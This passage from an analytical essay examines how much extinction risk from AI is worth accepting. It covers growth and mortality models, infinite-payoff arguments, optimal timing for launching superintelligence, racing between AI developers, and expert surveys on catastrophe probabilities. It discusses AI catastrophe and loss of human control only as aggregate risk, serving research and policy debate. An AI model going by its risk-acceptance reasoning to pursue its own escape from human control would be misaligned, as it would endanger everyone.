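For γ = 3: 1 − 317 / (6.5 × 66.7) = 26.9%

Nearly all of this comes from longer lives. If AI halved mortality and left growth at 2%, the cutoff would still be about 26% with γ = 2 and 25% with γ = 3. With a singularity but no longer lives, the cutoff would be only 7.1% with γ = 2 and 2.6% with γ = 3.

This is because the limit on utility applies to how good a year can be, and people who live longer get more years. Jones describes extinction risk and lower mortality as "in the same units", since both change how many years of life there will be. This is also why γ now has so little effect on the result.

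One could object that the model keeps the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and some of the benefit comes from there being more people. Jones replies with a world that has a constant number of births each year and a fixed lifespan. Doubling the lifespan doubles the number of people alive, and therefore total welfare. If we don't discount the future, that doubling justifies a risk of up to 50%.

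His reply shows that the result doesn't depend on the population growing forever. But the result still assumes that a person's second hundred years are as good as her first, and that adding them is as valuable as creating another person who lives for a hundred years. If later years add less, as Bernard Williams's view of very long lives suggests, the cutoff is lower. Jones also acknowledges that his planner, an imagined decision-maker who maximizes total welfare, treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, so they should accept less risk than the planner does.

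### How the infinite payoff returns

Now suppose the planner gives much more weight to future generations. Jones lowers the effective discount rate by 1.45 percentage points, to 0.55% without AI. If AI leaves mortality unchanged, the rate with AI is also 0.55%, but if AI halves mortality, it is only 0.05%. The singularity cutoffs move in opposite directions:

| | Ordinary discounting | Very low discounting |
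|---|---|---|
| Mortality unchanged, γ = 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| Mortality unchanged, γ = 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| Mortality halved, γ = 2 | 30.4% | 91.2% |
| Mortality halved, γ = 3 | 26.9% | 91.0% |

If AI does not change mortality, a patient planner should take less risk. Ordinary growth will make people rich eventually, so AI only brings the wealth forward, while extinction would destroy an enormous future. If AI halves mortality, a utility of 1 a year forever is worth 2,000 with AI and 182 without it. The future with AI is worth more than ten times as much, so even a 90% risk of extinction is acceptable.

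As the effective discount rate with AI approaches zero, the value of success grows without limit and the cutoff approaches 100%. CRRA utility with γ above 1 caps the utility of each year, but not the number of years or people, so an endless future makes the payoff infinite again, as in Pascal's wager.

This result holds only if the future without AI has a finite value. Suppose the effective discount rate is zero with or without AI, and γ is 2. Toby Ord assigns the infinite number ω to an endless stream of 1 a year. On that scale, a singularity is worth 7ω, and the future without AI is worth about 7ω − 50, since ordinary growth gradually closes the gap. Even a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction carries an infinite expected loss, while AI offers a gain of only about 50, so the cutoff is infinitely small. An infinite future can therefore justify almost any risk or practically none, depending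 on whether humanity could also have one without AI.

The number of people raises the same problem. The blogger harsimony (2024) argues in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* that an AI that could produce a singularity could surely affect births too, especially if digital minds count as people. In the modified model, the acceptable risk rises linearly with population growth and reaches 100% at a high enough rate, however low the limit on each person's yearly utility.

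harsimony's remedy is to make utility level off as the population grows as well. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable risk is 52% when every additional person counts equally, and 8% with a strongly curved utility function for population. The second figure is close to Jones's cutoff for a singularity that affects only consumption. To keep the cutoff low in general, a planner therefore has to limit the total value of all lives and years, and that brings back the objections to treating the trillionth life as worth almost nothing.

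### What the evidence on γ can show

If AI's main benefit is wealth, the cutoff depends heavily on γ. Economists estimate γ from how people save, insure themselves and spend. In *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, Groom and Maddison (2018) combined four methods, including one that infers the value of extra income from how governments tax people at different incomes. Their central estimate is 1.5, with a confidence interval that excludes 1. In Jones's formula, a γ of 1.5 gives a singularity cutoff of 1/4 × 2/3, or 16.7%, more than twice the cutoff for γ = 2.

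Other evidence puts γ at the boundary. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that separate people's attitude to risk from their willingness to shift consumption over time. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish some results more readily than others, they found a mean of 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. They also found that the values economists use in their models are systematically higher than the estimates. In a working-paper version, Irsova and her coauthors list 2.5, 5 and 10 as common choices.

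The disagreement is partly about method. Hammitt (2026) points out that nobody has an objective way to compare well-being between people, and that every way of estimating how the value of income changes with income needs strong assumptions. But even with a perfect estimate of γ at today's incomes, we would not know whether utility has a limit.

Whether the value of consumption has a limit depends on what happens at consumption levels far beyond any that economists have studied. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) notes that researchers know little about the value of extra income outside a range of roughly $14,000 to $140,000 a year, after taxes and benefits and adjusted for household size. At 10% growth, average American consumption would quadruple to $160,000 in 14 years.

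Suppose two people have the same preferences up to that level, with γ = 2. Beyond it, γ stays at 2 for one and drops to 1 for the other. No study of ordinary incomes could tell them apart. The table gives the cutoffs for both, and for another such pair whose γ is 1 at ordinary incomes. It uses Jones's other assumptions and leaves mortality unchanged.

| γ up to four times today's consumption | γ beyond that | Cutoff with 10% growth | Cutoff with a singularity |
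|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 14.3% | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 36.4% | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 12.3% | 18.0% |

For a singularity, whether the cutoff is 100% depends only on the unobserved part of the curve. Even with 10% growth, the cutoff can change roughly threefold depending on the curve's shape beyond four times today's consumption.

The case for a yearly limit therefore needs a different basis. The most plausible one is that a day has only 24 hours and a person can probably feel only so much happiness at any moment. But this doesn't establish how high the limit is, and the example of γ = 1.01 shows that a high limit allows almost as much risk as no limit at all. Data on today's consumption may also miss the benefits of entirely new goods that AI might create, since extra money now buys more of the goods that already exist. Jones's cutoffs of 7.1% and 2.6% follow from his assumptions,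 but the evidence on γ cannot confirm those assumptions for a world of unlimited wealth.

### A much stricter cutoff

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026, first released in 2025), Growiec and Prettner reach a far more cautious result with the same family of utility functions. They consider transformative AI, which would outperform people at every economically valuable task, a somewhat higher bar than AGI. In their main example, AI takes over decision-making and raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. If its goals conflict with human survival, however, everyone dies immediately. The discount rate is 3%.

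With γ = 1.5, which they consider realistic, the planner should accept an extinction risk of at most 0.28%. The cutoff falls to about 0.001% with γ = 2 and rises to 45% with γ = 1. With γ = 0.7, any risk short of certainty is acceptable.

Growiec and Prettner's result is strict largely because they set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, below which a person dies. Jones instead chooses ū so that a year of life is worth six years' consumption. Growiec and Prettner's published cutoffs imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. With γ = 1.5, present utility is then 99.5% of its upper limit, so even infinite consumption could raise the value of a year of life by less than half a percent.

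We can see how much this matters by keeping their growth and discount rates and setting the value of a year of life at six, as Jones does:

| γ | Growiec and Prettner's cutoff | Cutoff if a year of life is worth six years' consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk below 100% | Any risk below 100% |
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 7.8% |

With γ = 1.5, their utility function makes a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption. For an American who consumes $40,000 a year, that is $17 million for each year of life, or nearly $700 million for someone with 40 years left. Jones starts from $10 million for that person, which is much closer to what people actually give up to avoid the risk of death. The 0.28% cutoff is therefore probably far too low for a planner who cares only about the gains and losses in this model.

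Growiec and Prettner also consider dangers that arrive later. If AI were certain to cause extinction eventually, the planner with γ = 1.5 should deploy it only if extinction were at least 196 years away. With γ = 1, the minimum would be 42 years. If the danger instead grew steadily with consumption, the planner with γ = 1.5 should never deploy AI. These results have the same weakness, because they also assume that people today are already very close to the best life that consumption can provide.

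When utility has no upper limit, some of Growiec and Prettner's comparisons again involve infinite welfare. With γ = 0.7 and a discount rate of 1%, welfare is infinite in the future with 30% growth but finite in the future without AI, so any immediate extinction risk below 100% is acceptable. At a discount rate of 0.2%, welfare is infinite in both futures, and Growiec and Prettner leave the comparison undefined. Comparing Ord's running totals would favour AI, however small the chance of survival, because the total with 30% growth eventually exceeds any multiple of the total without AI. But if AI were certain to end humanity on some later date, only the future without AI would have infinite welfare, and the planner should reject AI no matter how distant that date was.

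Their conclusion about safety spending depends much less on where zero lies. With γ = 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, the figure is still about 80%. Giving up 87.5% only delays getting rich by seven years, because consumption that grows by 30% a year increases eightfold in that time. The calculation assumes that money can remove the risk entirely, but it shows why a planner who would accept a 45% risk when the only alternative is no AI would still pay a great deal to make AI safer first.

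## Deploying, waiting and racing when the stakes are finite

Some technology investors argue that AGI could be so valuable that companies should spend whatever it takes to build it. The investor Packy McCormick lays out this argument in *Infinity Missions*, an October 2024 essay in Not Boring, by comparing the race for AGI to Pascal's wager. In his comparison, investing in AGI has "practically infinite upside" and staying out has practically infinite downside, while a company that invests and finds AGI impossible loses only a finite sum.

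### Infinite upside and infinite loss

The essay describes how some executives think, which is not evidence that the prize is infinite. McCormick admits he uses the word "infinity" loosely, and the figures he reports are finite. He quotes the investor Gavin Baker, who thinks the people who control the largest technology companies expect the winner to gain tens or hundreds of trillions of dollars. According to Baker, Google's co-founder Larry Page has said he would rather go bankrupt than lose the race.

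An infinite prize would justify any finite budget even at odds of one in a trillion, but a finite prize has a break-even probability. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent $196 billion on research and infrastructure in 2023. If that were the whole cost of the gamble, they would need about a 2% chance of winning $10 trillion to break even, or a 0.2% chance of winning $100 trillion. Those may well be good bets, but a company that spends ten times as much on the same prize needs ten times the chance of winning it.

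McCormick applies the same rule to threats, and holds that we should accept any finite loss to avoid an infinite one. But if human extinction is an infinite loss and AGI might cause it, we should accept any finite loss to prevent AGI. The rule therefore supports unlimited spending both to build AGI and to prevent it. If we count both possibilities, the expected value of building AGI is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined, as it was for Pascal's rival gods. If we instead value the gain at ω and the loss at −ω, the result depends on whether success is more likely than extinction, a question the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

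### Waiting as a rival gamble

The claim that any nonzero chance wins rests on comparing building AGI now with never building it, but people could also build it later. Waiting still offers a chance at the same prize, and that chance is better if safety research lowers the risk in the meantime.

Suppose AGI would go well with a probability of 80% if deployed today and 95% after ten more years of safety work, but there is a 1% chance of some other disaster ending humanity during those years. Waiting then has a 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94%, chance of success. If we treat the value of success as ordinary infinity, the two options have equal expected value. If we rank them by probability, waiting is better because 0.94ω is greater than 0.8ω, and the benefits that people miss during the ten years can't change this because they are finite.

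An infinite prize is therefore a reason to wait. Suppose the extinction risk from AGI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, while humanity has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of destroying itself in some other way. The chance of eventually winning the prize is highest if humanity waits about 29 years, when the risk from AGI is just under 1%.

This calculation treats the prize as belonging to humanity as a whole, so a person's death before AGI arrives doesn't count as a loss. Many people alive today would die during a 29-year wait, and for them the wait would be as bad as never building AGI.

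### Bostrom's go/no-go model

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people now alive should want someone to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. He thinks this comparison is better than the one critics often make to Russian roulette.

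His simplest model allows only two choices, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus a median age of a little over 30. With it, medicine might keep everyone's mortality at the level of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. At about 0.07% a year, that gives a life expectancy of 1 / 0.0007, or around 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

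(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

This is the risk cutoff again, measured in years of life. It is much higher than the cutoff of about 30% that Jones found for AI that halves mortality, mainly because Bostrom's people live 35 times as long instead of twice as long. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

### The best time to launch

Bostrom then lets people choose the launch date. Until then, everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which gives them a life expectancy of 40 more years. Safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year.

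Suppose the risk from launching is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers it to 45% and raises the chance of surviving the launch from 50% to 55%. That 10% relative improvement is well worth a 2.5% chance of dying during the year. If the risk is already down to 10%, another year raises the chance of survival only from 90% to 91%, which is too little to justify the same 2.5% chance of dying.

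The two effects balance at a risk of

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is mortality before the launch, m₁ is mortality after it, and r is the rate at which the risk falls. The starting risk doesn't appear in the formula. It affects how long people have to wait, but not the level of risk at which they should stop waiting.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
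|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits come when safety research moves at an intermediate speed or when the starting risk is very high. If research is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done.

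The formula still gives a finite wait if success would make people immortal. Setting m₁ to zero makes the payoff infinite, but when the risk starts at 50%, the best wait falls only from 9.4 years to 9.1. When it starts at 20%, the best wait falls from eight months to about five. Even people who could gain an infinitely long life should wait for better odds, as long as they are likely enough to survive until the launch.

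Bostrom next considers people who care less about the distant future. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The cutoff for launching now rather than never drops from 97% to 44%. Immortality would raise it only to 45%, because discounting limits the value of an endless life.

People should launch sooner if life after a successful launch is twice as good as life today, but later if extra years matter less to them the more they already expect. Bostrom models the declining value of extra years with CRRA utility for length of life, using a γ of 0.26 from health economics, so that a life twice as long is about 1.7 times as good. The table shows the best wait if the risk falls by 10% a year.

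| Assumptions | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discounting, and life is twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years |
| The same, with diminishing returns to extra life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The waits would be much longer if life beyond about 70 added almost nothing, a view Bostrom calls the "full cup". He rejects it because people who see little value in extreme old age are probably thinking of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

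### Pausing early or late

Safety research will probably advance unevenly, and Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after developers have built AGI but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the actual system and get its help. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for another year, and then more slowly. The best pause after reaching AGI is about nine months if the risk is 20% today, and 1.3 years if it is 50%.

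If people could also speed up the first stage in that scenario, they should skip the five years and pause for 1.3 years at the end, whether the risk starts at 20% or 50%. Bostrom summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

A late pause is useful only if an undeployed AGI is reasonably safe to keep. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) argues against a late pause, using a model in which a powerful system is dangerous even while its developers hold it back. In its main case, a month's delay reduces risk most at the start of the final period of development. From about the sixteenth month, delay adds risk because the existing system is already dangerous and little development remains for new safety knowledge to make safer. The paper acknowledges that a late pause could be better if stronger AI made safety research much more productive, as Bostrom expects. Nobody has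 yet studied a finished AGI, so it is hard to say which assumption is more accurate.

Bostrom also considers safety tests. With these, people need a plan to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. For someone who believes that any nonzero chance is good enough, only a result that made failure certain could change the decision.

### Objections to counting only people now alive

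Bostrom considers only people now alive and leaves future generations for later work. Excluding them greatly shortens the best wait. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months in his first timing model, compared with 29 years in the calculation for humanity as a whole. He notes that his earlier work found very long delays could be best if future generations count.

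In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey tactic", arguing for a bold claim and retreating to a modest one under criticism. On his account, Bostrom can make a case for speed and then say that he was only working out what one viewpoint implies. Haggstrom also objects that the model measures people's interests in years of life and ignores most of their other preferences. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. That is a guess, but it supports his main demand that nobody take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

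Readers of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised similar objections, and Bostrom answered several of them. He declined to argue that his viewpoint is the correct one, but said it might be part of a more plausible view. On preferences, he pointed out that people who want a later launch for their children's sake may want an earlier one for their parents'. On consent, he replied that a patient can decide for herself and still benefit from an analysis of the risks. He also agreed that people would plausibly quote the paper as a general case for speed.

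One reader argued that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to risk everything for a slim chance of immortality. Under the go/no-go model, a generation with 30 years left should have accepted a 97% chance of human extinction for a 3% chance of living 1,400 years. Had one done so, almost certainly nobody alive today would exist. Bostrom replied that governments already put the living far ahead of distant generations, and that philosophers often work out what a position implies without endorsing it. This is a good defence of writing the paper, but it doesn't show that anyone should set policy by it, and Bostrom doesn't claim that they should.

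He also warns that a badly designed pause could do harm. It might move development to less careful countries or into secret military projects, or allow computing power to build up so that progress would be sudden when the pause ended.

### Entering a race

So far we have assumed that somebody can choose the launch date for everyone. In practice, several companies and governments are competing to build AGI, and none of them controls the others.

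A firm that believes in an infinite prize should enter the race if it has any chance of winning. With n evenly matched firms, each has a 1/n chance, so its expected payoff is ∞/n, which is still ∞. Adding rivals or raising the risk of catastrophe makes no difference as long as some chance of winning remains.

If the prize is finite, the cost of entering the race and the chance of winning can both matter. Suppose entering costs $200 billion, and AGI has an 80% chance of being safe. Safe AGI is worth $10 trillion to the winner, and unsafe AGI is worth nothing. If n firms are equally likely to win, each firm's expected prize is $8 trillion / n, so entering is worth the cost only if there are fewer than 40 firms.

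That ignores what a catastrophe would cost the firm. If only one firm can build AGI, it can avoid a catastrophe by staying out. It should stay out if it values the loss from a catastrophe at more than $39 trillion, because a 20% chance of losing $39 trillion cancels the expected profit of $7.8 trillion.

Now suppose a rival will build AGI with the same risk whatever the firm does. Staying out no longer prevents the catastrophe. If the firm values the loss at $100 trillion, it expects to lose $20 trillion by staying out and $16.2 trillion by entering, because entering gives it an even chance of the prize. It should enter, even though it would be better off if nobody built AGI.

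### Racing at a loss

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study a more detailed version of this problem. Firms in their model divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk rises.

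They find a critical market size below which achieving AGI has a positive expected value for the firms. Above it, the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

With only a few firms, giving each of them more resources can make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra on safety. Once the number of firms passes the critical size, more resources increase the risk. Limiting access to computing power could therefore reduce the risk when there are many firms but increase it when there are few.

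Whether more rivals make a race more dangerous depends on how the risk arises. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models players who choose how far to push an unsafe activity, knowing that passing an unknown threshold would endanger everyone's survival. In this model, danger arises once there are two players, but adding more makes the outcome less reckless. A plausible reason is that each player then has a smaller chance of the prize and so less to gain from taking risks.

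### The suicide region

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two players who are both close to deploying AGI. Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it, π the probability that it is safe and D the cost of a catastrophe to each player. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Being second: −(1 − π)D

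The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying first is better whenever V is greater than I / π, however large D is. But the first player's expected payoff is positive only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D) / π. Tan calls the range of V between these two values the suicide region, where players race to deploy even though their expected payoff is negative.

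The table assumes that AGI is 80% likely to be safe and measures everything in multiples of the deployment cost. The last column is for a planner who counts both players' losses.

| Cost of a catastrophe to each player | Players race if AGI is worth more than | Deploying first has a positive expected value above | A planner deploys above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.25 | 26.25 | 51.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 251.25 | 501.25 |

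A worse catastrophe does nothing to slow the race, and it widens the range of values at which racing is a mistake for everyone.

It can even make the players more eager to race. Suppose each believes that its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Each then has an extra reason to go first, equal to a tenth of the harm a catastrophe would do. If that harm were infinite, a player who thought its own AGI safer by one part in a trillion would have an infinite reason to race.

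The weak point of the argument is the payoff for being second, which assumes that the rival deploys. If neither player deploys, both get zero. In the suicide region, that is better than deploying first, so a player who trusts its rival to hold back should hold back too. Tan acknowledges a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable when the cost of a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. He replies that their model describes the period before a race, whereas his players already expect their rivals to accelerate. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters if each side can verify what the other is doing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes rivals more likely to race, so a country that treats its rival's acceleration as inevitable may help cause it.

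Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. One is to make players deposit money beforehand and forfeit it if they deploy an uncertified AGI. The penalty would have to be twice one player's loss from the catastrophe to make players as cautious as the planner, and Tan admits nobody could pay that. The other is to give the loser a share of the prize. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100, a share of 48.8% is enough to match the planner's caution. A share below half is enough only because the prize is finite. If AGI were worth ω, a player offered 49.9% for losing would still have an infinite incentive to go first, and only an exactly equal split would remove it.

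### What restraint can achieve

Developers might also slow down voluntarily. Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda expect that if one firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, which could leave them all better off. Gan (2026) finds in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that rivals respond only partly, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab.

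Gan models three labs competing for a finite prize as they move from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the labs race, this takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, it takes 69 months and the chance is 4.1%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a published scenario, so the model can't be used to estimate how dangerous a real race would be. It does show that labs with a finite prize and a shared risk can all do better by agreeing to go more slowly.

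In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed and no penalties. Gan expects the labs to race as fast as before, because each still gains as much from speeding up. Audits could still reduce the risk by making labs work harder on safety, but in his model, even if every lab spent a quarter of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%.

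## Whether arguments about AI risk depend on tiny probabilities

Critics sometimes accuse people who worry about an AI catastrophe of repeating Pascal's wager. They say these people think human extinction would be so bad that even a negligible chance of it justifies any precaution, just as Pascal thought a chance of salvation justified a life of piety.

The writer Cory Doctorow makes this charge in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, an April 2026 post on his blog Pluralistic. He had recently shared a stage in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, who won a Turing Award for his work on deep learning. By Doctorow's account, Bengio insisted that because superhuman AI might do terrible things, it would be irresponsible not to guard against it. This struck Doctorow as "an AI-inflected version of Pascal's wager".

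### Knowing when the bet is lost

Doctorow objects to the wager because nobody can tell when they have lost it. He estimates that the world has already spent more than $1.4 trillion trying to build superhuman AI, and he reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks it will take another $2 trillion to $3 trillion. If that fails too, believers can still say that spending another trillion will work.

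This is a good objection to betting on an infinite prize, but a finite prize gives the gambler a reason to stop. Suppose an investor thinks there is an even chance that superhuman AI is possible and that, if it is, each trillion dollars spent has an even chance of producing it. She values success at $50 trillion, so she will spend another trillion only if its chance of working is above 2%. That chance is 2.9% after four failures and 1.5% after five, so she stops after the fifth.

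The objection also applies mainly to people who are paying to build superhuman AI, whereas Bengio wants protection from it. Precautions can be reasonable even if they turn out to be unnecessary, just as people whose houses never burn down may still have been right to buy fire insurance.

Doctorow says he doesn't believe current techniques will lead to intelligence at all. He and Bengio therefore disagree largely about how likely the danger is, and comparing Bengio to Pascal doesn't settle that question.

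### The probabilities people give

The usual reply to the charge is that people who worry about AI don't think the chance of catastrophe is tiny. In 2023 Bengio put it at 20%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which also quotes an estimate of 10–25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% in his TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026).

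Other specialists' estimates in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from less than 0.01% (Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy).

Surveys give a better idea of what researchers think as a group. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had published in leading AI venues. They randomly gave each person one of three versions of a question about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods puts the response rate at 15%. The group repeated the survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

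The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports newer forecasts, which a panel of AI experts gave in May and June 2026. The institute asked them about a smaller catastrophe, in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

| Survey | Question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5% |
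| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Human inability to control AI causes it | 10% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, if AI progress is slow | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | 10% |

Doctors and insurers deal with probabilities like these every day. Pascal's mugger, by comparison, had a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of keeping his promise.

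### What the estimates can and cannot show

The estimates show that many people who know the technology well take the danger seriously, and that their concern doesn't depend on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. But we can't tell from the estimates how large the danger is, because there are no past cases of superhuman AI to check them against.

The answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet researchers asked the narrower question gave a median of 10%, while those asked the broader one gave 5%.

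The wording may matter far more than that. AI Impacts cites a 2023 study in which people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when they were shown examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". A reduction of that size would turn 5% into about one in 20 million. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that people who have thought a lot about advanced AI give similar or slightly higher numbers than those who haven't. The reply is reasonable, but the effect deserves more study because it could make the estimated risk tiny.

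Estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate before a public event at Harvard was in the 40–60% range. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most. The 2023 survey is less vulnerable to this self-selection. Its invitation didn't mention risk, and the median was also 5% among researchers who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

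O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, think that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. In mid-2024 they asked more than 4,000 researchers to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, and 11% named malicious use. This result doesn't contradict the other surveys, because someone can worry most about malicious use and still think there is a 5% chance of extinction.

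Irving says he isn't claiming that his 50% estimate is precise. He uses it to express his view that several basic questions about AI are still open and will probably remain open until it is too late to act. That is a reason to avoid both very high and very low estimates, but it doesn't favor 50% over 10%.

Disagreement among experts doesn't make the risk negligible either. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group of concerned experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and a group of skeptics put it at 0.12%. Someone who trusts both groups equally should estimate about 10%. Even the skeptics' figure, about one in 830, isn't tiny.

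### What a 1% risk is worth

A moderate risk can justify a lot of spending without any appeal to infinite losses or future generations. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will be built and asks how much Americans should pay to make it safer.

US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide on safety measures. This is a way of pricing small risks, so avoiding a one-in-100,000 chance of death is worth about $100. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth

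1% × $10 million = $100,000

per person. Annual US GDP per person is about $85,000, so Americans should be willing to give up more than a year's output to remove a 1% risk of extinction. Over 20 years, that would be about 6% of GDP a year. For comparison, Jones estimates that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

The same arithmetic shows when a risk is too small to justify much spending. At the skeptics' estimate of 0.12%, removing the risk is worth $12,000 per person, but at one in 20 million it is worth 50 cents.

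Money probably can't remove the whole risk, so Jones builds a model in which spending has diminishing returns. His main case makes these assumptions:

- There is a single 1% risk of extinction, ten years from now.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- A life today is worth about 180 years of average consumption.
- Future generations don't count.

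Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best level of spending falls to 5.9% of GDP. He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including initial risks from zero to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the simulations. It was at least 1% in about 65% of them and zero in a third, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

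These results look too high, because they conflict with the $10 million value of life that Jones starts from. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, while reducing the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in this March 2025 draft. Jones counts the safety benefits of ten years of spending but, in effect, the cost of only one.

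The table shows the best annual spending under his formula and under the same formula with all ten years of costs included.

| Risk of extinction without spending | Jones's formula | With ten years of costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP | Nothing |
| 2% | 23.2% of GDP | Nothing |
| 5% | 32.6% of GDP | 8.3% of GDP |
| 10% | 39.5% of GDP | 15.8% of GDP |

With the full costs, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk is above about 2.4%. At the researchers' median estimate of 5%, the best level of spending is still 8.3% of GDP a year. Jones also considers giving some weight to future people, by including a future population as large as today's in which each life is worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This raises the best level of spending at a 1% risk from zero to about 5% of GDP.

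All of this depends on how much safety spending reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. If the first few billion dollars of research reduced it more than Jones's formula implies, some spending would be worthwhile at a 1% risk even without counting future people.

Whether to build AGI at all is a separate question. By Jones's earlier cutoffs, a 5% risk could be worth taking for a large enough gain in wealth, but Irving's 50% would be too high under ordinary discounting even if AI also doubled life expectancy.

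### One person's share

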